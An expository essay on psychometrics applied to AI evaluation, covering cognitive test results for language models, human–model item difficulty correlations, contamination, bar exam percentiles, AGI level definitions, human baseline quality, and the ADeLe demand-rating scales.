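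### Digit span and other tests of ability

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave ten models parts of the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. They converted the questions into prompts, and clinical psychologists scored the answers against norms for people aged 25 to 29. Nine of the models scored at or above the 99.5th percentile for working memory, and eight scored at or above the 98th for verbal comprehension. Of the six models that could process images, five were below the 1st percentile for perceptual reasoning and one was at the 10th. The researchers couldn't calculate a full IQ because they had no fair way to test processing speed.

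These models are now long out of date, but the results show how a test can measure a different ability in a model than in a person. In digit span, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats them in the same order, in reverse or in numerical order. The person has to hold the digits in mind because the examiner doesn't repeat them. A language model receives the digits as text in its context window, the text it can draw on while it writes an answer. The digits are still there when it replies, so repeating them is more like copying from a sheet of paper. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that access to the full context gave models an advantage on some of the tests.

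All ten models repeated nine digits forwards, the most that the test allows. That put Gemini Nano, a small model designed to run on a device, at the 99.6th percentile, but it managed only three digits backwards, which put it at the 2nd percentile. Only about 1% of people have a gap that large, because a person needs to remember the digits for both tasks. Nano could copy the digits but had trouble reversing them. Other failures had nothing to do with memory. For example, when the instructions told models to listen, some replied that they were text-based assistants and couldn't hear.

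A digit span test can measure how well a model finds and rearranges information in its context. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the context window as working memory, which is reasonable if "working memory" means the information available for the current task. Giving the model a percentile is harder to defend, because unlike the model, the people in the norm group couldn't see the digits while they answered.

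*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* tries to separate remembering information from working with it. In its test of spatial working memory, a token is in one of eight boxes, and the player opens boxes one at a time until it turns up. It then moves to a box that hasn't held it before, and this continues until every box has held it. A good player avoids boxes that can't contain the token. The score is

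(tokens found / tokens to find) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

For example, a player who finds 6 of the 8 tokens and makes 4 avoidable errors in 40 guesses scores 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. A harder version has 12 boxes and two tokens.

The models had a record of all their earlier moves in context. Eleven people who took the test both ways averaged 0.98 with such a record and 0.90 without it, so most of their errors without it came from forgetting. Several models scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures, even though they had the full record. The researchers conclude that models struggle to use information they already have, whereas people have trouble remembering the state of the game.

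Part of the models' difficulty may have been reading the pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when it received the same information as text alongside the image. The perceptual scores from 2024 are ambiguous in the same way, since a model that can't make out the shapes in a puzzle will fail it however well it reasons. In the newer study, weaker models more often made basic mistakes, such as naming a box that didn't exist, while stronger ones more often lost track of which boxes they had ruled out.

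Some tests remain useful even when the test-taker has a record of earlier moves. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the record never contains the sorting rule, so a model still has to infer it from feedback. People's average score rose only from 0.78 to 0.84 when they had the record, and more models reached the human range on this test than on the others.

The format also affected people and models differently on puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices. People averaged 81% on the picture version and about 44% on a version made of letters and symbols, while models did better on the symbols. This looks like differential functioning, but the two versions weren't translations of each other, the picture score came from an earlier study, and only nine people took each form of the symbol version.

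The test versions that were hard for people also tended to be hard for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.79, close to the typical agreement between two people (0.79). For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative. Newer or stronger models might therefore fail in more human-like ways, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Are the same questions hard for people and models?

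A test built to rank people from weak to strong might also rank models that way if questions that are hard for people tend to be hard for models. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) suggests measuring this by estimating each item's difficulty separately for people and models, then correlating the two sets of estimates. In a simulation with 50 items, the correlation fell as more items functioned differently for the two groups, even when the groups were equally able.

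Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, using four sets of exam questions that students had answered. They gave the questions to 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and used a Rasch model to estimate how difficult each question was for them.

| Questions | Rank correlation between human and model difficulty | Questions that at least about 90% of models solved | Share of the hardest third for people that about 90% of models solved |
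|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 0.13 | 76% | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 36% | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 46% | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 55% | 32% |

All four correlations are positive but weak. They probably understate the agreement, because many questions were too easy for the models. If nearly every model solves three quarters of the medical questions, the data contain little information about which of those questions are harder for models. The SAT questions also have only three levels of human difficulty, which makes a high correlation harder to reach. At most 1.3% of the questions were among the easiest third for people but answered incorrectly by more than half of the models. These are all text exam questions, and tests with pictures might give a different result.

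The *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a word game with fewer problems of this kind, gave similar correlations. Players make as many words as they can from a given set of letters. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used data from 10,000 human solvers per puzzle and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between human difficulty and models' misses. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that measures such as the number of steps in a solution mostly correlated weakly with difficulty for models, but these measures are only rough guides to what people find hard.

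Models can also put items in the right order of difficulty and still get the difficulty values wrong. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models preserve much of the human order of difficulty on some tests and much less on others. In one case the typical error in an item's difficulty was 1.90 units, when the items ranged only from −2 to 2. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), models simulated people responding to items on digital skills. An item on scanning for malware came out 5.6 units harder than the average item in one version and 8.7 in another, three to four times the entire range of difficulties for people. Because the models were imitating people, this shows how inaccurate the imitation can be, not how well the models themselves could do.

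There is less evidence on loadings. In *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022), models' answers to language questions helped predict several statistics from human testing. Those answers were no better than a random baseline at predicting how strongly each item correlated with people's total scores, a rough equivalent of the item's loading. The models were much weaker than current ones, so this result may no longer hold.

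These studies partly support the defender. Human difficulty is a useful first guess about difficulty for models, especially in mathematics. But a correlation of 0.4 still allows many items like the shape-counting one, whose difficulty differs greatly between people and models, and even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the intercepts were equal.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contain the test questions or close copies of them. The model may then recall an answer without having the ability the question is meant to test. Suppose a model can solve 40% of new questions but has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 questions on a test. Its expected score is 30 + 0.4 × 70, or 58. If human scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, memorisation raises the model from the 16th percentile to the 79th.

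Contamination is a form of differential item functioning in which memorised questions become easier for one model but not for other test-takers. It is especially hard to correct because each model may have seen different questions, and developers rarely publish their training data. A correction that works for one model may not work for the next version.

A model's score may drop if evaluators rephrase the questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise. A drop suggests that the model memorised the original questions but doesn't prove it, because the new ones may be harder. Sühr and colleagues cite a study that recreated two well-known image recognition tests. The models kept roughly the same ranking on the new versions, but their accuracy changed. Evaluators could separate the two explanations by also giving both versions to people. If people do equally well on both and the model does worse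 on the new one, memorisation becomes more likely.

Secret questions give better protection, as do questions that a program can generate, like the symbol puzzles in the neuropsychological study, but the type of question may still be familiar to the model. Raven's puzzles are meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and most people in a norm group have had little practice at them. A developer, however, can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles without using any from the test. The model's score may then reflect real skill at such puzzles but be weak evidence of how it handles problems that are new to it.

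### Strengths that hide weaknesses

A model can also get the right answer legitimately but by using a different ability from the one being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and describe two common ones. Developers make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by putting huge amounts of material, such as an entire codebase, into its context window. They also connect models to search tools, which reduces false statements but hides how unreliable the model's own recall is.

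A contortion works until a task exceeds what the substitute can do. For example, an assistant that keeps a day's emails in its context can answer questions about them as if it remembered them. After several months, there may be too many emails to fit, or so many that the model overlooks the relevant one. Hendrycks and colleagues add that long contexts take a lot of computation and don't scale to work that builds up over weeks. Search has a similar limit because a model can retrieve facts from documents without learning anything from its own experience.

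People compensate too, by writing shopping lists and using calculators. But human norms specify which aids were available. Someone who took a digit span test with a notepad would get an excellent score, but psychologists wouldn't take it as evidence of excellent memory. Testers can rule out some workarounds by starting a new session or turning off search, as the AGI score requires, but they can't rule out all of them because nobody has a complete list of the ways a model might solve a task.

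### A paper on CHC theory that doesn't test it

In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) claims to show that CHC theory and language models are fundamentally incompatible. Models answered questions on four of the theory's broad abilities. Reddy marked each answer twice, once by checking for an exact match with the expected answer and once by asking another AI model whether the answer contained the right idea. Across 1,800 answers, the two sets of marks had a correlation of only 0.175. Reddy attributes this low correlation to applying human categories to machines.

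The design can't support that conclusion, because no people answered the questions and Reddy didn't compare factors, loadings or item difficulties between people and models. A low correlation between two ways of marking the same answers shows that at least one of them is unreliable. Exact matching is a likely cause, because it marks "The capital of France is Paris" wrong when the expected answer is "Paris". Any test marked this rigidly would have the same problem.

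The results also contradict each other. The abstract reports exact-match accuracy near zero on knowledge questions and, in the next sentence, 100% for every model. The AI judge scored GPT-5 higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four abilities, yet GPT-5's IQ is 100 and Gemini's is 121. Reddy calculates that the odds of eight models all getting perfect scores on 50 questions by chance are about 1 in 10 to the power of 120. This assumes that every answer was an independent guess with a 50% chance of being right, so it shows only that the models weren't guessing. CHC theory may still suit language models badly, but this paper provides no evidence either way.

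### Does it matter how a model gets the answer?

Many people who test AI only want to know what it can do. If a model translates a contract correctly, the client has no reason to care whether it worked the way a human translator would. DeepMind's list of faculties follows the same principle. On this view, it doesn't matter that a model's "working memory" is text in a context window, as long as the model can use the information.

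*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) shows how differently people and models can work even when their scores are similar. The researchers gave 30 short tasks, most of them from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and collected 50 runs from each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and models had statistically similar scores on 13 of the tasks. For each task, the researchers trained a program to tell people from models using details of how they had worked, such as whether they repeated a choice after winning or which items in a list they forgot.

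The measure of success was the probability that the program would rate a random person as more human than a random model run, where 0.5 is guessing. On the 13 tasks with similar scores, it averaged 0.88 when it used the details and 0.55 when it used only the scores. The models saw screenshots and sent commands through software, so some of the differences may come from this setup rather than from how they solved the problem. Repeated runs of the same model may also share patterns that make them easy to recognise. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that people and models can get similar scores using different methods.

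People who care only about achievement never claimed that models and humans use the same methods, but a difference in method still limits what they can conclude from a score. A model that solves 95% of a fair sample of fractions problems can solve fractions problems, whatever its method. But the school in the earlier example used the fractions test to decide who was ready for algebra. That decision relies on a link between fractions and algebra in children, who tend to learn both in similar ways. The link may not hold for a model that uses another method, so evaluators have to check it separately.

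### Validation by prediction

Researchers can directly check whether models' scores on a human test predict how well the models do on other tasks. If so, the scores are useful whether or not they reflect the ability the test measures in people.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ten models' average scores on the three human tests correlated 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. Differences in model size could produce this correlation, just as they can produce a general factor. Sühr and colleagues add that if the standard benchmarks don't measure intelligence, agreement with them is not evidence that a new test measures it.

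More specific predictions are more informative. Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety test, for example, had to correlate with some measures and not with others. The study paired each human test with a benchmark that should require the same ability. Scores on the picture version of Raven's puzzles correlated 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, but only 0.09 with the general average. We would expect this pattern if the puzzles measured abstract visual reasoning and not general capability, although the ARC-AGI 2 result comes from just six models. The other two correlations were weaker, at 0.43 between spatial working memory and a test of finding information in long texts, and 0.24 between card sorting and a test of switching tasks. With ten models, neither is distinguishable from chance. Scales that rate how much of each ability a task demands have also predicted models' success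 on new questions, without models taking human tests.

A test can predict how models will perform without making their scores comparable with people's. In the three-item example, more able models have a better chance on every item, so the totals would rank models correctly and could predict their performance elsewhere. A comparison with people would still be wrong by a full unit. Evaluators can validate a human test on models alone if they only want to choose between two models, but they also need equal intercepts for models and people to claim that a model has reached human level.

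Predictions that work for people can also fail for models. A law graduate who passes the bar exam seldom invents a court case, so there is little need for the exam to test for this. Sühr and colleagues warn that reports of AI passing the exam encourage misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

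## What does a human percentile say about an AI system?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, with a score in about the top 10% of test-takers. GPT-4 is now out of date, but the result is still useful because a later researcher calculated the same score's percentile in several other groups of people.

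### One score, four norm groups

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and most states publish only pass rates, because a licence depends on passing and not on rank. OpenAI gave no source for the percentile it reported. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that 298 is close to the 90th percentile on an unofficial conversion chart from Illinois, but only on the chart for the February exam.

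February candidates are an unusual group because most law graduates take the exam in July, and many who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. The median score on the February chart was about 264, compared with 282 on the July chart. The same answers therefore rank much lower in other groups.

| Norm group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
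|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. Martínez estimated the other two from national data, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. First-time candidates average 287.6, and the pass rate in New York implies a standard deviation of about 35. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore (298 − 287.6) / 35, or 0.30, standard deviations above the average, which puts it at the 62nd percentile. In most states the pass mark is 270, and about 31% of first-time candidates score below it. Of every 100 first-time candidates, GPT-4 outscored 62, including the 31 who failed, so it outscored 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%.

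These percentiles are consistent because each compares GPT-4 with a different group. None of them is needed to tell whether GPT-4 would pass, because its score of 298 is above the pass mark of 270. The last row is the one to use for comparing it with qualified lawyers, though it covers only people who have just qualified. The essay figures are also uncertain because the lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays didn't have the official marking guide and knew that a model had written them. They marked the essays by comparing them with sample answers from successful candidates. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first gave GPT-4 the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion.

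### Percentiles as levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) uses percentiles to define stages of AI progress. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. The levels apply to narrow systems, such as chess programs, as well as to general ones. To count as Competent AGI, a system must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues didn't specify which tasks or how many, and didn't propose a benchmark.

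The norm group for each task is adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This avoids giving a system credit for beating people who can't do the task at all, but it makes the levels hard to compare across tasks. If 2% of adults can read sheet music, a system at the 50th percentile among them is at the 99th among all adults. For a task that nearly everyone can do, the two percentiles are almost the same. A "Competent" rating can therefore describe an ability that is ordinary or rare among all adults. Someone also has to decide how much skill a person needs to join the norm group.

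A percentile also doesn't reflect the kinds of mistakes a system makes. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. But it sometimes drew hands incorrectly and produced illegible text, which would be surprising from a person who drew that well.

In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, proposed a protocol that uses a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as its only norm group. They reason that real work depends on knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully in adulthood, often through schooling. People and systems would do the same tasks with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. For each of the ten faculties, evaluators would average the task scores or combine them using item response theory,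 then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperformed.

This norm group leaves out adults who left school early, so a system would usually get a lower percentile than it would among all adults. But the norm group is the same for reasoning and social cognition, which makes it possible to compare a system's strengths and weaknesses.

### Above the median in all ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues describe several possible profiles, including a system that scores above the sample's median in all ten faculties. They expect such a system to do well in many real situations. Most people don't score above the median in all ten, so calling this human-level performance would be misleading.

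Half of the sample is above the median in any one faculty. If the faculties were independent, the proportion above it in all ten would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. But mental abilities correlate, so someone above the median in one is more likely to be above it in the others.

The probability that a person scores above the median in all ten faculties is easy to calculate if scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates 0.5. We can model a person's score in faculty i as Zᵢ − Z₀, where Z₀ to Z₁₀ are eleven independent random numbers from the same bell curve. Any two scores share Z₀, which accounts for half of each score's variance, so their correlation is 0.5. The median score is zero, and all ten scores are above it only when Z₀ is the smallest of the eleven numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1 in 11. Other correlations require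 a numerical calculation.

| Correlation between every pair of faculties | People above the median in all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.3 | About 1 in 27 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.7 | About 1 in 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 |

The correlations between DeepMind's faculties will be unknown until somebody tests a large sample of people on all of them. Niileksela and colleagues found average correlations between pairs of human abilities that were generally above 0.30, so the middle rows are the most plausible. If the correlation is 0.5, calling this rule human-level implies that ten out of eleven adults are below human level.

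A system exactly at the median in every faculty would outscore only 1 person in 11 in all ten faculties, and each of the other ten people would outscore it in at least one. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in every faculty can match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately but needn't be true of all ten together.

The rule is more useful as a check for serious weaknesses. A person who is bad at planning can choose a job that needs little of it, whereas users may give a general-purpose system any kind of work. But the rule is sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a system is above the median in all ten faculties, and each test has a 95% chance of showing this. If the errors are independent, the system has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of passing all ten tests. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to report the uncertainty in each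 score, partly because the same system can produce very different results when it repeats a task.

They also suggest that a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample. If the correlation between each pair of faculties were 0.5, only about 1 person in 100,000 would reach that level in all ten. Even so, about 7% of people would beat a system exactly at the 99th percentile in at least one faculty.

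Other definitions are looser. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human, which it specifies as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. It predicts that the first such system will be superhuman on many of them. "Most" is much easier to satisfy than "all", since it is not unusual for a person to be better than the median at six things out of ten. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Huang gave no definition or threshold, and that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence.

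### Who the humans are

A percentile is only as reliable as the human baseline behind it. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises the problems that Kevin Wei and colleagues documented in their 2025 review of such baselines: small samples, samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty. Romero and colleagues add that the people tested are often graduate students, collaborators or online workers, and they propose recalibrating results to the world's population.

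Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found many of these problems in SuperGLUE, an influential set of ten language tests. The best AI systems outscored people on six of the ten. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, people scored 89.0% and the best of five leading systems scored 92.4%. But people answered only 100 questions, about 3% of the test, while the systems answered all of it. The standard error of the human score is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or 3.1 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 95%. The systems' lead could easily be due to chance in which questions people were given.

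The "human" score in these comparisons often combined several people's answers. On BoolQ and several other tests, researchers used the majority answer of five workers. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. A system that scored 90% would then be below the human baseline but above every individual worker. On another SuperGLUE test, researchers averaged individual scores instead, so "above human level" meant different things within one benchmark.

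Pay also varied, from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and the researchers didn't report it for some tests. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced effort and therefore human scores, which would raise every AI system's percentile.

Four papers from 2026 are examples of more recent practice, though they can't show how common that practice is. *AwarenessBench* tests cognitive abilities, *PICon* tests whether chatbots playing a character stay consistent, *M3-BENCH* uses social games, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* compares people and AI on a mix of tasks.

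| Source | People | Recruitment | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AwarenessBench* | 36 | 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers | $70 for up to about five hours |
| *PICon* | 63 | Snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others | $30 |
| *M3-BENCH* | Target of 50 | Whoever was available on a crowdsourcing site | Hourly rate |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 420 | Online fact checkers with experience of evaluating AI | £15 an hour |

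A group of 12 people is too small for a useful percentile. If a system's true position is the median, it will outscore between 3 and 9 people in a random group of 12 about 96% of the time, so the evaluator could report anything from the 25th to the 75th percentile. A sample of 50 narrows that range to roughly the 36th to the 64th.

Larger samples don't correct biased recruitment. *PICon* recruited people in five waves and stopped when the average scores stabilized. This is good evidence that more people of the same kind wouldn't have changed the averages much. But the recruits were friends of friends, who may all differ from the general population in the same way, as the paper acknowledges.

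One of the largest recent studies of human performance on an AI benchmark used ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 game-like environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Participants got about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each environment they solved. Each person had one attempt at an environment, and most environments were tried by around ten people.

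ARC Prize describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each environment. But in the 25 environments with public results, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. In one environment, 12 of the 14 people who tried it failed. A system that solved half of the environments would fall far short of 100% but still do better than the average participant.

ARC Prize also changed its reference point for efficiency. It first compared the number of actions a system took on each level with the second-best person's, then switched to the median so that one lucky run wouldn't set the standard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. This median includes only people who completed the level. On the hardest levels that may be two people, who are probably better than average players,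 so Astra's lead over a typical participant was probably larger than the comparison suggests.

Readers can judge a human baseline only if the report describes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with all of STREAM's recommendations. The developers reported many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

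### Time, tools and repeated attempts

Even a large representative sample gives a misleading percentile if people and systems take the test under different conditions. Bar candidates have six hours to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and can't consult books. Martínez points out that GPT-4 in effect took the exam open-book, because it had been trained on so much legal text. It also didn't get tired or run out of time.

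Instructions can matter as much as the choice of norm group. When Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions with only a request to answer them, it got 70.9% right. With example questions, model answers and a description of the exam, it got 79.5%, which raised its percentile among people who had passed from the 48th to the 82nd. Bar candidates also prepare with sample questions, so the higher figure may be the fairer comparison, but a lawyer who types a question into a chatbot without examples will get accuracy closer to the lower figure.

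For newer systems, the surrounding software makes a similar difference. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. In a third setup, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built tools such as a maze solver. The people in the study had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the result from this setup as the performance of the model and its tools together.

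Repeated attempts can change a percentile even more. Suppose people get one attempt at each question and average 60% correct, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Suppose also that a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt, and that its attempts are independent.

| Rule for the model | Expected score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 25th |
| At least one of three attempts is right | 87.5% | 97th |
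| All three attempts are right | 12.5% | Below the 1st |

Only the method in the first row treats the model and the people alike. The second can be informative if a user can easily check answers and keep the best one, and the third if mistakes have serious consequences. In either case, calculating a percentile requires giving people the same number of attempts as the model. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts released in November 2026, takes the stricter approach. It checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

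### Why norms age

Test publishers have to update their norms periodically because populations change. In many countries, average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. At that rate, an average person taking a test with 20-year-old norms would score about 106 and appear to be at the 66th percentile. An AI system that gave the same answers would get the same inflated score.

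AI itself may now be making norms go out of date faster. People increasingly use AI tools at work, so an unaided person's performance may no longer represent what would happen without the system being tested. Morris and colleagues leave open whether a human baseline should allow such tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For example, they think that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids may be a more informative test of whether it is safe enough than comparing it with a driver who has none.

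Current studies differ on whether people in the human baseline can use AI tools. *AwarenessBench* banned search engines and chatbots, while *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* let people use AI as long as they didn't rely on it exclusively. When people can use AI, the human score includes some AI performance. That score is likely to rise as the tools improve, so an AI system whose answers never changed would drop to a lower percentile. A ban keeps the comparison more stable but makes it less relevant to workplaces where everyone has the tools.

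Norms can also become outdated because the test changes. AI developers often replace a benchmark once systems have mastered it, and Romero and colleagues point out that a human baseline for the old questions is then of little use. The new questions need new human data, which may be expensive to collect if only specialists can answer them.

### Beyond the best people in the sample

A percentile can't distinguish between two systems that both outperform everyone in the norm group. In mathematics, the best AI systems of 2026 outperform everyone in any ordinary sample of adults. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Few adults with an upper secondary education could solve even one of them. Astra and a model that solved only 5% of the problems would probably both outrank everyone in a representative sample of 1,000 people, so they would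 get the same percentile.

Astra has also nearly reached the test's maximum score, which is a separate limit. Developers can raise that limit by writing harder problems, but harder problems don't help with the percentiles, because even more people would score zero. The AGI Society's report gives an extreme example. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. No mathematician had solved the problem, so even a norm group made up entirely of mathematicians would give every system that solved it the same percentile.

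Testers could try to extend the scale by reporting standard deviations above the mean. But if scores followed a bell curve, only about 1 person in 32,000 would score more than four standard deviations above the mean, or above 160 on an IQ-style scale. Most samples contain nobody at that level, so testers can't check whether the curve still holds there, let alone at six or eight standard deviations.

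Beating the best person in a sample also has no fixed meaning, because the top score tends to rise with the size of the sample. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest score among 100 people is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 among 1,000 people and 3.9 among 10,000. The top score also depends on a single person, who might have been lucky or might easily not have taken part. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the sample's maximum in every faculty, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

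The same problem affects the Superhuman level, which requires a system to outperform 100% of humans. Suppose a system beats all 1,000 people in a random sample of the world's adults. If 0.3% of adults (more than 15 million people) could beat it, there would be about a 5% chance that the sample included none of them. In chess, testers can look for those people directly because tournaments have already identified the best players, but no such tournaments exist for most of DeepMind's ten faculties.

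## Can task difficulty be put on scales anchored to people?

Researchers can compare AI systems that beat everyone in a norm group by rating the difficulty of each task and describing each system by the hardest tasks it can usually do. Difficulty can still be measured relative to people, either by how many people can do a task (such as one in a thousand) or by how long it takes a skilled person (such as four hours for a programmer). Both measures are now in use, and the first grew out of a method for rating tasks without testing any people.

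### Rating what a task demands

That method is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026). ADeLe has 18 rubrics, each for rating one kind of demand a task can make, from level 0 (none) to level 5+ (very high). Each level has three example tasks.

Eleven of the rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension. Zhou and colleagues adapted these from seven of the 14 abilities on Tolan and colleagues' list. Another five rubrics cover fields of knowledge, and the last two cover things that make a task harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unusual the task is, which matters because a model may have memorised a familiar one. Volume is the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. For example, getting ten simple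 additions all right is harder than getting one right, but requires no more skill with numbers. Zhou and colleagues also record the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 questions. Three of them rated each question, then discussed any large disagreements. On an index where 0 is the agreement expected from random ratings and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with the researchers' final ratings averaged 0.86 and was lowest, at 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences. The researchers' agreement with each other before discussion averaged 0.83.

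These figures show that GPT-4o applied the rubrics much as the researchers did, but not that independent raters would agree or that a question rated 4 is harder than one rated 3.

### From demand levels to an ability

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure a model's knowledge of natural sciences. Many science questions also demand difficult reasoning, so the evaluator keeps only the questions where no other demand is rated higher than natural science. The evaluator then calculates the share of these questions that the model gets right at each level and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

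For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, this left 3,785 questions and gave an ability of 4.3. The model should therefore solve about half of the questions at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. It averaged 62% on the 3,785 questions, but that average depends on the mix of questions. Zhou and colleagues calculate that including 500 copies of every level-5 question would reduce it to below 40%. The ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level wouldn't change.

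The ability score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike a factor score or an ordinary item response estimate. This makes it a criterion-referenced score. Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands can help explain a failure. If a model's abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low.

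The method is less reliable for strong models. The 5+ category covers every level from 5 up, but few questions in the set are that hard. Some of the 15 models in the study have estimated abilities above 5, which come from extending the curve beyond the data. To limit this extrapolation, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and gave it half of the total weight, so the estimates for the best models depend partly on that choice. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, came out in 2024, so the problem would be worse for current systems. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the 5+ category into levels from 5 to 10.

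### What the ratings show about benchmarks

A good test of logical reasoning needs questions that require many different levels of logical reasoning and little of any other ability. Most of the 20 benchmarks failed to meet one or the other of these requirements. A set of Chinese civil service questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also made considerable demands on almost every other ability. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time (TimeQA, TimeDial and TempReason) covered too narrow a range of levels to distinguish a good model from a very good one. Most questions across the 20 benchmarks required no spatial reasoning and no understanding of other minds.

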